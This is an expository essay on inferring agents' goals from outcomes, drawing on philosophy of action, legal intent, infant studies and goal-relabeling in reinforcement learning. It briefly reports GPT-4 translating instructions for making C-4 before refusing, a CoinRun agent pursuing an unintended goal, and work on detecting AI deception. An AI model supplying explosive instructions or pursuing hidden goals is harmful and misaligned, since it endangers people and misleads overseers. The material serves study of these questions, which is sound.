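# Inferring an agent's goals from the outcomes it reached

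## What the step from outcome to goal assumes

Goal inference means using what an agent does, or where it ends up, to work out what it wants. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, an animal, a company, a robot or a chess program. In the simplest form of goal inference, an observer looks only at the outcome the agent reached and concludes that the agent wanted it. This often works, since most people who walk into a bakery do want something from it. But this step depends on several assumptions that people rarely state, and if one of them is false, the conclusion can be false even though the observer got every fact right.

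### Terms

An *outcome* is the state of affairs that resulted, whether or not anyone wanted it. A *goal* is a state of affairs toward which an agent directs its behaviour, even if it never gets there. An *intention* is a commitment to bring something about, which guides what the agent does. Intentions are narrower than wishes. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) points out that a person can want a lot of money but cannot intend a lot of money, because people intend only their own actions.

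An *action* is something an agent does, rather than something that happens to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* introduces this difference with Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what raising an arm involves beyond the arm going up. If a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles them, the sleeper has not raised it. A *choice* is the selection of one option when the agent had others. A *preference* is a ranking of options, such as rye bread above white. Philosophers and economists dispute whether a preference is a state of mind or only a summary of the agent's choices.

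Three more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. A *reward function* is a rule that scores states or actions, and researchers use it as a formal stand-in for goals. To train a robot arm to pursue many goals, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) gave each goal its own reward function in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, with a score of minus one at every step until the goal is met and zero once it is. The states and actions in a trajectory do not include the goal, so someone has to get it from the designer's instructions or infer it.

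### Ana at the bakery

Ana leaves home one morning and reaches the door of a bakery twenty minutes later. Someone who saw her leave and arrive knows the outcome, but at least five explanations fit it.

The simplest explanation is that Ana wanted to go to the bakery and went. But she may have been heading for the railway station and, though she knew the way, turned left instead of right because she was distracted. Or she may have mistaken the bakery for the station, because a friend had told her to look for a brick building with a clock and the bakery has a clock. Or she may have taken the bus to the station, and roadworks forced the driver onto another route, where he let everyone off outside the bakery. Or she may have been on her way to the library, which is just past the bakery, and the observer stopped watching too soon.

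To get from "Ana reached the bakery" to "the bakery was Ana's goal", the observer needs four premises.

- Control: Ana's own action, and not chance or somebody else, settled where she ended up.
- Understanding: Ana knew what her options were and what each would lead to.
- Competent choice: Ana picked the option that served her goals best, or nearly.
- Aim: Ana was after the bakery itself, and not something that merely took her past it or came along with it.

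Control, understanding and competent choice together support the conclusion that the course of action ending at the bakery served Ana's goals about as well as any open to her. That conclusion is still about the whole course of action, including the walk and whatever lies around the next corner. The premise of aim adds that the bakery was the part she did it for. This is so close to the final conclusion that an observer who already knew it would not need the other premises. Observers usually don't know it but assume it, by treating the last thing they saw as the thing the agent was after.

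In the bus story, the assumption of control fails because Ana chose the bus but roadworks determined the stop. Understanding fails when she mistakes the bakery for the station, though walking to the clock was sensible given what she believed. Competent choice fails when she absent-mindedly turns left, because she knew which street led where and still took one that didn't serve her. In the library story, only aim fails. All four assumptions hold only when Ana wanted the bakery and went there.

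False beliefs and bungled choices are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. If Ana turned left because she thought the station was that way, the wrong turn was a failure of understanding, but her path through the streets would be exactly the same. An observer can also infer the right goal from a false assumption. Suppose Ana had wanted bread all along and had boarded the bus meaning to walk back from the station. The roadworks would have left her where she wanted to be, and the observer would be right that the bakery was her goal, despite wrongly assuming that she had controlled the outcome.

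Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated a case similar to Ana's morning. Alice, an agent in a small grid of streets, follows the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, turns off when she is nearly there, and eats at a donut shop. The outcome suggests that she wanted donuts, but she had passed up an identical donut shop slightly closer to her starting point. Their program, which infers preferences from an agent's path, found two main explanations. Either Alice's choices were very noisy, or she preferred the cafe when she set out and gave in to temptation on the way. For another walker's route, they supposed that a noodle shop had closed, so the walker might have been heading there without knowing about the closure. In both cases, an observer who recorded only the final meal would have lacked the details of the route or town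 that counted against inferring the agent's goal directly from the meal.

### The premises in ordinary judgement, law and software

People apply something close to these premises when they decide whether someone did a thing on purpose. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes experiments that Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe published in 1997. In one, 141 students read about a darts novice who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on the first try and then misses badly. While 77% agreed that the novice wanted to hit it, only 16% thought the novice did so intentionally. That rose to 55% when the novice hit it twice in a row. In another experiment, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to decide whether a group of friends goes to the movies. It lands on tails, so they go. When David wanted to see the movie, knew that tails meant going, and had learned to control how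 a coin lands, 76% said he made it land on tails intentionally. Only 3% said so when he had the same wish and knowledge but lacked the skill.

David's skill corresponds to control, his knowledge of what tails stood for to understanding, and his wish to see the movie to aim. Competent choice has no clear counterpart, perhaps because the stories gave the characters so few choices. The samples were students, so some caution is needed. In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar repeated the first of the 1997 studies with groups of 46 and 817 people and again found high agreement about which behaviours are intentional, but did not include the darts or the coin.

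People can have the right concept and still over-apply it. When they cannot see whether an agent had control, they lean toward assuming that it did. In *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) showed 42 participants the same video of a finger going down on a key 24 times. They told the participants that sometimes the person pressed the key and sometimes a mechanism pulled the finger down. In fact, the mechanism pulled the finger down in the video. Participants judged the movement intentional in 62.5% of trials, modestly above the 50% or so expected from guessing. A larger online version also found an excess.

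English law limits a similar inference. Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a court or jury need not infer that a person intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions, but must decide from all the evidence.

Software that infers goals needs its premises stated explicitly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a method for inferring an agent's desires, beliefs and destination from its path. It explicitly assumes that the agent follows a nearly shortest path to its goal, with some noise, that its beliefs stay fixed, and that it has a single goal per episode. If the agent chose its route very irrationally, its behaviour would no longer indicate its intention. Such a system could treat Ana's absent-minded turn as noise, but its assumptions would not hold if she changed her mind halfway.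 *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets stricter conditions for identifying a goal from behavioural experiments. The experimenter must observe everything and be free to design new test environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to each new environment. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

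### Two practices that rely on the inference

Engineers who train robots often use hindsight relabeling, which means recording a run as if the state it reached had been its goal and training on it as a success. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. Their algorithm stores each run once under the goal the robot was pursuing and again under a goal it happened to achieve. This is possible because the goal affects the robot's actions but not how the environment responds to them. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) describes the second copy as stored "as if the agent intended on reaching this state from the very beginning". *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025)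 develops new variants of the technique.

Economists infer preferences from choices, a method they call revealed preference. In the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), X counts as at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and so remove mental states from the theory. Most economists did not go that far, but they still derive rankings from observed choices. Starting from a choice rather than just an outcome ensures that the agent had some control over what happened, since a shopper who takes a rye loaf when a white one is beside it has at least acted. It does not ensure that the agent understood the options. A shopper who takes the rye loaf believing it is white "reveals" a ranking that she may not have.

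### Useful labels and true attributions

A robot can learn from a run relabeled as if its goal were the spot where the puck came to rest, even though it never aimed there. A goal label can therefore be useful for a particular purpose even when the agent never had that goal. People easily mistake the label's usefulness for evidence that the agent had the goal.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) argued that the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is to ascribe goals and information to it and work out the most rational move given both. An opponent can do this without being committed to the view that the machine really has beliefs and desires. The prediction depends on the opponent being right about the machine's goals (its aim) and information (its understanding), and on the machine being rational (choosing competently). When a prediction about a person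 fails, Dennett observed, we first revise our view of what the person knew or how they weigh their goals, and only later question their rationality.

Suppose the roadworks last a month. An observer who believes that Ana's goal is the bakery predicts that she will turn up outside it every weekday morning, and is right all month. When the bus goes back to its old route, that prediction fails on the first day, while predictions based on the station being her goal would still be correct. Even during the roadworks, a friend who believed her goal was the bakery and so bought her a pastry course for her birthday would have chosen badly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) analyse the prediction problem formally in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They conclude that if an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal, observers can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in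 new situations, but that there is a theoretical limit to how much they can predict from behavioural data alone.

Some researchers doubt that behavioural tests can show whether a claim about an agent's goal is true. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition on which an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour well. Their example is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so aimless wandering fits the hypothesis that the mouse is looking for cheese as well as any behaviour could. Defenders of the definition can reply that the mouse scores zero in this case. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. In another maze every path leads into a black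 hole, so random and optimal movement again look alike. Both mazes are extreme versions of Ana's bus ride. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, and nothing more objective than that. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that several attributions of beliefs and goals may yield identical predictions in the situations that matter, and that there may be no fact about which of them is correct.

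Behaviourists and mentalists disagree about what makes the attribution of a goal true, but neither has to accept that a single outcome is enough. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs merely re-describe what people do, and defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons. A behaviourist might say that the question of truth is empty, but still has grounds for rejecting "Ana's goal is the bakery" in the bus story. A pattern of behaviour covers what Ana does on other days and other routes, so a single arrival outside a shop is not a pattern.

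The slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" conflates the two questions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected in 2025 that by this rule the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. The hospital aims to cure everyone but lacks the control to do so, while the buses' emissions are a side effect of moving passengers rather than an aim. Many readers defended the slogan as a useful reminder that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at some other one. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed that this is worth considering but objected that the slogan presents one possible explanation as the only one.

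## Intended outcomes, accidents and side effects

In the library story, only the premise about Ana's aim is false, because she is just walking past the bakery. In 1943, three researchers proposed defining aims roughly as the states in which behaviour ends, which would let an observer identify them directly. Objections to this definition led later philosophers and computer scientists to ask how behaviour changes when circumstances change, which a single final state cannot show.

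### Purpose as a final condition

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets out to describe animals and machines in the same terms, using only their inputs and outputs. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

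They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal was a final condition, such as hitting a target, that puts the object in "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock does not, although its maker had a purpose, because it moves toward no particular final condition. A gun does not either, because someone can fire it at random as easily as at a target.

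Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal steers the object. If a torpedo drifts left of its target ship, the signal turns it right. A machine that overcorrects swings wider and wider and misses. They compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient makes larger and larger swings until the water spills. The final condition is spilt water, but the patient's purpose was to bring the glass to the mouth, so the goal differs from the state reached. Their definition of purposeful behaviour separates the two through the phrase "may be interpreted as directed to", which they admitted was vague.

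Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that almost any process has a purpose on this definition. He noted that even a still object "behaves" in their sense if other things move around it. They had also left "correlation" undefined. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and every process that stops leaves its object in some relationship to something. A pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind settles back to its lowest point, so its purpose would be to hang straight down. By the same reasoning, the purpose of Ana's diverted bus would have been to stand outside the bakery. Taylor suspected that anyone who singles out one state as a machine's goal is relying, without saying so, on the purposes of the people who use it.

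Ralph Barton Perry made a similar point decades earlier in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (Perry, 1917). He wrote that when a moving body slows down and stops, its earlier motion no more happened for the sake of the moment of rest than for any later moment, even though the state of rest strikes us as new and remarkable. An observer who stops watching when Ana reaches the bakery door makes her arrival stand out in much the same way.

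In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel count as purposeful. They also proposed that an observer can test a suspected goal by placing the system in different situations. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later developed this idea using two properties. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if it compensates when something knocks it off course. A homing torpedo has both properties to a high degree, while a ball at the bottom of a bowl has them only slightly, since it rolls back after a push but does nothing to return once someone lifts it out.

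### Missing goals and competing goals

Israel Scheffler raised two further problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). One is that a goal may never come about, or may not exist at all. In an example he used later, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door and seems to be trying to get out, though it never does. The feedback account has even more trouble with people who search for a lost city that never existed, because there are no signals from the city to correct their course.

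An agent's goal can't be defined simply as what it would have done if nothing had stopped it, because the goal may change once the obstacle is gone. Suppose a dog is trying to get out through a closed door on a freezing day. If the door opened, the dog might feel the cold and decide to stay, even though it had been trying to leave a minute earlier. Adding "provided that its goal did not change" would make the definition circular. Other philosophers proposed that a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal, as the dial on a thermostat represents a temperature even when the heating has broken down. Critics answered that the dial represents a temperature only to the people who read it.

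Scheffler's other problem is that one outcome can fit several goals. When a baby cries and its mother comes in with a bottle, the crying has brought milk, company and probably a light in the room. An observer can't tell from the outcome alone which of these the baby wanted. Watching every night would not help if the milk and the mother always arrived together. The observer could learn more if the mother came without the bottle one night and someone else brought it the next. Programs that infer reward functions have the same problem, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

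### Reasons, accidents and adjustment

When the agent is a person, an observer can also ask why they acted. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where the question asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the person can answer "I wasn't aware I was doing that." In her main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills a house's water supply with poisoned water and kills the people inside. If he is an assassin, he does each step to bring about the next. But a man who knows about the poison and pumps only because it is his job and he wants his pay makes the same movements, with the same result. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the deaths were the man's goal or a side effect.

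Anscombe also imagined a shopper who goes round town with a list while a detective follows him, writing down whatever he buys. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the detective's record. Someone who infers goals from outcomes has only a record like the detective's, which can be completely accurate and still differ from the shopper's list.

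An observer who knows that an agent wanted an outcome, and that this wish caused it, still cannot safely infer that the agent brought it about intentionally. Donald Davidson gives an example in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows he could get rid of them by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His wish caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that the wish has to cause the action in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

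Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, deal with the climber by requiring that an agent have at least two available actions before any of them counts as intended. They argue that the climber no longer had an alternative when his nerve failed. This gives the right answer, in effect by treating the case as a failure of control rather than a question about his aim. But applying the requirement means knowing that he couldn't have held on, which an observer who sees only his hand opening on the rope doesn't know.

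Michael Bratman distinguished intended outcomes from expected side effects by how an intention guides further action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he compared two bomber pilots who attack a munitions factory beside a school. Both expect the bombs to kill the children. The terror bomber wants their deaths to demoralise the enemy, while the strategic bomber wants only to destroy the factory. If each learned that a planned troop movement would cause the enemy to evacuate the school first, only the terror bomber would have a reason to stop the movement, because he needs the children to be there. The two missions look alike unless something threatens to prevent the deaths.

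How someone adjusts their actions shows what they are aiming at, but not always what they intend in the stricter sense of being committed to it. In an example of Bratman's, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, steering a missile toward a target in each. He knows he cannot hit both targets, because the games are linked and both shut down if he is about to. He tries for both anyway, since this gives him the best chance of hitting one, and he hits target 1. Although he hit it intentionally, he treated the two targets alike, so if he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2, and a rational person does not intend two things he knows he cannot both do. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither, though hitting each was a goal of his. An observer who goes by the result would credit him with one goal and miss the other, which he pursued just as hard.

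### A formal test of intent

Bratman asked what an agent does when something threatens the result. Another test is what the agent would do if the result were certain to come about anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a mathematical definition on this idea. In its simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

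In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the insurance at 100 and the trouble of arson at −10, so the fire is worth 90 to him. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and he would have no reason to burn it. He therefore intends to get the money. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car, leaving the garage alone would be worth nothing to him and he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

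Guaranteeing one outcome at a time is too simple a test when an agent acts for several reasons. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 7, so giving is worth 5. If she were guaranteed one benefit either way, not giving would be worth 4, and she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, not giving would be worth 8, and she would keep her money. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but she doesn't intend this, because removing it from a set of guaranteed outcomes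 never changes whether not giving is at least as good.

The last refinement deals with chance. A spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which is sometimes to the east and sometimes to the west. Now and then a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into the mines by itself. The spy wanted that result too, but did not bring it about. So the definition attaches intentions to particular circumstances and leaves out those in which the result would have come about whatever the agent did. In full, it compares two quantities:

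- the expected value to the agent of the policy it follows; and
- the expected value of some alternative policy, if the outcomes in question, in the circumstances in question, came out as they would have under the policy it follows.

The agent intends those outcomes if the alternative is at least as valuable and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would have made it so.

Ward and colleagues define intention relative to the agent's own model of the world. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, so in his own model running him over served no purpose, even though an observer would find a motive, a plan and a dead uncle. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent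 intends an outcome in their sense, the agent's decision causes it in the agent's own model. The definition therefore already includes what the agent believes about its control and its options.

Lawyers call aiming at an outcome direct intent. Many legal systems also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, such as the deaths of passengers when a man bombs a plane to collect insurance on it. Everyday judgements of intent can also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring about its effect on the environment. When the effect was harmful, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said the chairman helped it intentionally when the effect was beneficial. The chairman was aiming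 for profit in both stories, so people who call an outcome intentional do not always mean that the agent was aiming at it.

The earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also fixes outcomes and asks whether the agent would still act, but it has two stages. It first finds which variables the agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives. It then counts as intended the best value the agent thinks possible. By this definition, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death, because the surgeon meant to affect the patient's survival and death was not the best possibility. Ward and colleagues object that the best possibility may be one the agent cannot influence. Their example is a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program even more. On the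 older definition, the program intends the "watching" that happens during sleep, which it can't cause, and not the watching that its recommendations cause.

Both definitions depend on which alternatives one compares. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way. The result also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and so stops before it reaches five others. That person intends only the hit if the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events, but intends the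 death if the model treats them as one event.

### Testing the aims of machines

Observers rarely know an agent's values and beliefs, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* adds a second definition that uses behaviour alone. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent does, the outcome was intended, subject to the same rule about smallest sets.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and the subjective definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses the best policy however the environment changes, and it must keep its old policy over an alternative only when the old one is strictly better. If an optimal agent changes its policy once it is sure of the insurance money, the old policy can't still be strictly better, so the money was part of the reason for it. Conversely, if the guarantee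 makes an alternative at least as good, the second condition means the agent will switch. Without these conditions, the two definitions can disagree. A muddled Bob might burn the garage after the cheque has arrived, although the cheque was all he wanted. A nervous Bob might call off the fire because a letter about Alice's car had rattled him, although he never cared about the car. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the definitions may also agree about an imperfect agent.

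The test works well on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. It reached the coin repeatedly, and anyone inferring its goal from those outcomes would have said it wanted coins. But when the researchers put the coin right in front of it, it still ran past to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been enough of a reason by itself for running there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural definition it intended to get the coin.

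Results with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, are harder to interpret. When the researchers told it to get a user to say "banana", it gave hints about yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple", as one would expect if it intended the user to say "banana". In another trial, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once the user had the knowledge. The researchers suggest two other explanations: the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or it may have changed how the model weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome.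 The test requires a change that guarantees the outcome without affecting the agent's beliefs or goals, which is hard to arrange with a language model because it receives everything as text.

### Infants watching failures and accidents

Psychologists have used failures and accidents to test whether very young children judge a person's goal by the outcome. Andrew Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 infants aged 18 months with five toys, one of them a dumbbell that could be pulled apart. Some infants saw an adult pull it apart. Others saw the adult try and fail, with a hand slipping off the end each time, so they never saw the dumbbell in two pieces. When given the toys, infants in both groups completed the intended act on about four of the five, while infants in the control groups did so on fewer than two. An infant who copied the outcome of the failed attempts would have left the dumbbell whole. In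 a further experiment with 60 infants, either a person or a mechanical device with pincers made the same slipping movements. Afterwards, 60% of the infants who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device.

Later work supports the finding but leaves its explanation open. Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello (1999) replicated the effect in 18-month-olds but not in 12-month-olds. Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman (2002) found that infants completed the acts about as often after displays that drew attention to the important parts of the toys without showing a failed attempt. Infants may therefore have noticed what the toy could do rather than what the adult wanted. Meltzoff's device is some evidence against this explanation because it moved like the hand, but a strange machine may also have drawn attention away from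 the toy.

Accidents are a different kind of test, because the act does produce a result. Malinda Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed 20 infants aged 14 to 18 months an adult doing two things to an object, after which something interesting happened, such as a light coming on. The adult said "There!" after one action and "Woops!" after the other. When given a turn, the infants copied almost twice as many of the intended actions as the accidental ones. They could have done this without any idea of intention, by avoiding whatever came with an unhappy noise. Elena Sakkalou and Merideth Gattis (2012) used foreign words instead and still found that infants copied more of the intended actions, so knowing what "woops" means can't be the explanation, though tone of voice still could be.

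György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) kept the outcome the same and varied the adult's options. Infants aged 14 months watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, either with her hands free on the table or while she was holding a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the 13 infants in the hands-free group used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of the 14 in the other group. Gergely and colleagues argued that the infants thought she had chosen the head touch when her hands were free, and had been forced into it when they were busy. As with the two jobs, what seems to be part of an agent's aim depends on what else the agent could have done.

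Those groups were small, and several teams have revisited the experiment. Király, Gergely Csibra and Gergely (2013) found the difference again when the woman first made eye contact and talked to the infant, but not when the infant merely looked on. Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed a simpler cause. To bring their heads down to the lamp, infants have to prop themselves up with their hands on the table, which is also where the woman's free hands had been. Infants seldom copied her when her hands were free but off the table. Miriam Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket just distracted infants, and found that how often they copied the head touch depended on how distracting the scene was. The original contrast has been replicated in some conditions, but it is no longer clear that it arises because infants work out what the woman was trying to do.

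## Treating the state reached as the goal

In Meltzoff's experiment, infants who had watched an adult's hand slip off a dumbbell pulled the dumbbell apart, so they did not treat the state the adult had reached as the adult's goal. Hindsight relabeling always treats the state reached as the goal. A robot can learn from such a label even if it never aimed for that state. But choosing a good label involves the same mathematics as inferring what an agent wants, so it is easy to mistake the label for evidence of what the robot wanted.

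### From a failed run to a training example

Reinforcement learning works by comparing actions that led to more reward with actions that led to less. If a program loses a point at every step until it reaches its goal, and it never reaches the goal, every action scores the same, so there is no difference to learn from. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle in which a program flips one digit at a time in a row of zeros and ones until the row matches a target. A row of 40 digits has about a trillion settings, so a program that starts out flipping digits at random will practically never reach the target.

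One remedy is to reward progress as well, for example by scoring how close the row is to the target. That works for the puzzle, but with a real robot somebody has to decide what counts as progress. An earlier team that taught a robot to stack one brick on another needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms.

Hindsight Experience Replay keeps the simple reward and changes the goal. Suppose the row has three digits, starts at 000 and has 111 as its target. The program flips the first digit, then the second, then the first again, which gives 100, 110 and finally 010.

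1. The program stores the run with the goal it was pursuing, 111. All three steps score −1.
2. It copies the run and replaces the goal with the row it ended on, 010.
3. It scores the copy again. The first two steps still score −1, but the third now scores 0, because it reaches the new goal.
4. It trains on both versions.

The program can learn from the copy that flipping the first digit of 110 is the right move if the target is 010. Since the program takes the target as an input, practice on targets it happened to hit can carry over to targets it has never hit. The program made these flips while heading for 111, so the learning algorithm has to be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. With a standard off-policy algorithm, Andrychowicz and colleagues could solve rows of up to 13 digits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

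They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. Relabeling was crucial to getting the training to work at all, and the resulting policies also worked on a physical robot. In these tasks the new goal was only the position of the box or puck in the final state, not the whole state. The algorithm would also have allowed a goal that included the arm's final posture and the distance between its fingers. The engineers chose the object's position because they cared about it, much as someone watching Ana writes down "bakery" and not "brick building with a clock".

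The idea goes back to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which deals with agents whose goal keeps changing. For each place, first move and possible goal, Kaelbling's program estimates how many steps it takes to reach the goal. The estimate is one step plus the best estimate from wherever that move leads. After a single move, the program can therefore update its estimates for every goal at once, whichever goal it was heading for. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling wrote that in this calculation "the goal is relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". The method needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning, the standard algorithm of the time.

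Updating every goal takes a lot of computation when there are many of them, so most later work picks one goal or a few. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, revive Kaelbling's version with a network that handles 512 goals in one pass, about 264 times faster than copying each run 512 times. They imagine someone who walks to the supermarket and passes the dentist and a road to the gym on the way. The same walk is a successful example for the supermarket and the dentist, an unsuccessful but useful example for the gym, and a negative example for the office. Although the walk shows how to get to the dentist, it doesn't show that the walker wanted to go there.

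### Imitating relabeled runs

Andrychowicz and colleagues still used rewards. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) dropped them and had the program copy its own relabeled runs as if they were an expert's, a method they call goal-conditioned supervised learning. The program pairs any moment in a run with any later moment, and treats the action it took at the first as the right one for reaching the later state in that number of steps. A run of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples. The program trains on them, collects new runs with its improved policy, and repeats.

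Copying a program helps even when it has only just started learning, because Ghosh and colleagues count an agent as successful if it is in the goal state at the last step, however long it took to get there. The three-digit run meets this standard, since the row read 010 at step three. It also wasted two flips, because flipping the middle digit once would have been enough. Ghosh and colleagues point out that relabeled runs are optimal when the aim is to maximise the chance of arriving, but not when it is to minimise the time. The premise of competent choice therefore holds here by definition, because every run succeeds at reaching the state it ended in.

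They prove that in a deterministic environment, a policy that perfectly imitates the relabeled runs is also the best possible policy for reaching goals, provided the original runs tried every action often enough. If chance affects the results, a run that succeeded by luck can look skilful.

Copying relabeled runs is less useful when the program needs to reach the goal quickly. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) treats these runs as sub-optimal demonstrations. In its experiments, Q-learning on relabeled runs beat plain imitation of them, and adding imitation to Q-learning made the results worse. Imitation helped only when the program copied just the actions it estimated had brought it closer to the goal. In the three-digit run, this rule would drop the first flip, which took the row further from 010, and keep the other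 two.

### Relabeling as inference about goals

Hindsight relabeling began as a heuristic that worked in practice. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng et al., 2020) showed that it is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

Their version of inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent that usually does well but sometimes errs, and errs less often the more an error costs. Write R(run, goal) for the total reward that a run earns when scored against a goal. The model says that an agent with that goal produces the run with a probability proportional to e^R(run, goal), multiplied by the probability that the environment responds as it did. To make the probabilities add up to one, divide by a normalizing term Z(goal), which is the sum of these quantities over every possible run. The environment's responses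 don't depend on the goal, so they cancel when an observer applies Bayes' rule and asks which goal lay behind a given run:

P(goal | run) is proportional to P(goal) × e^R(run, goal) ÷ Z(goal).

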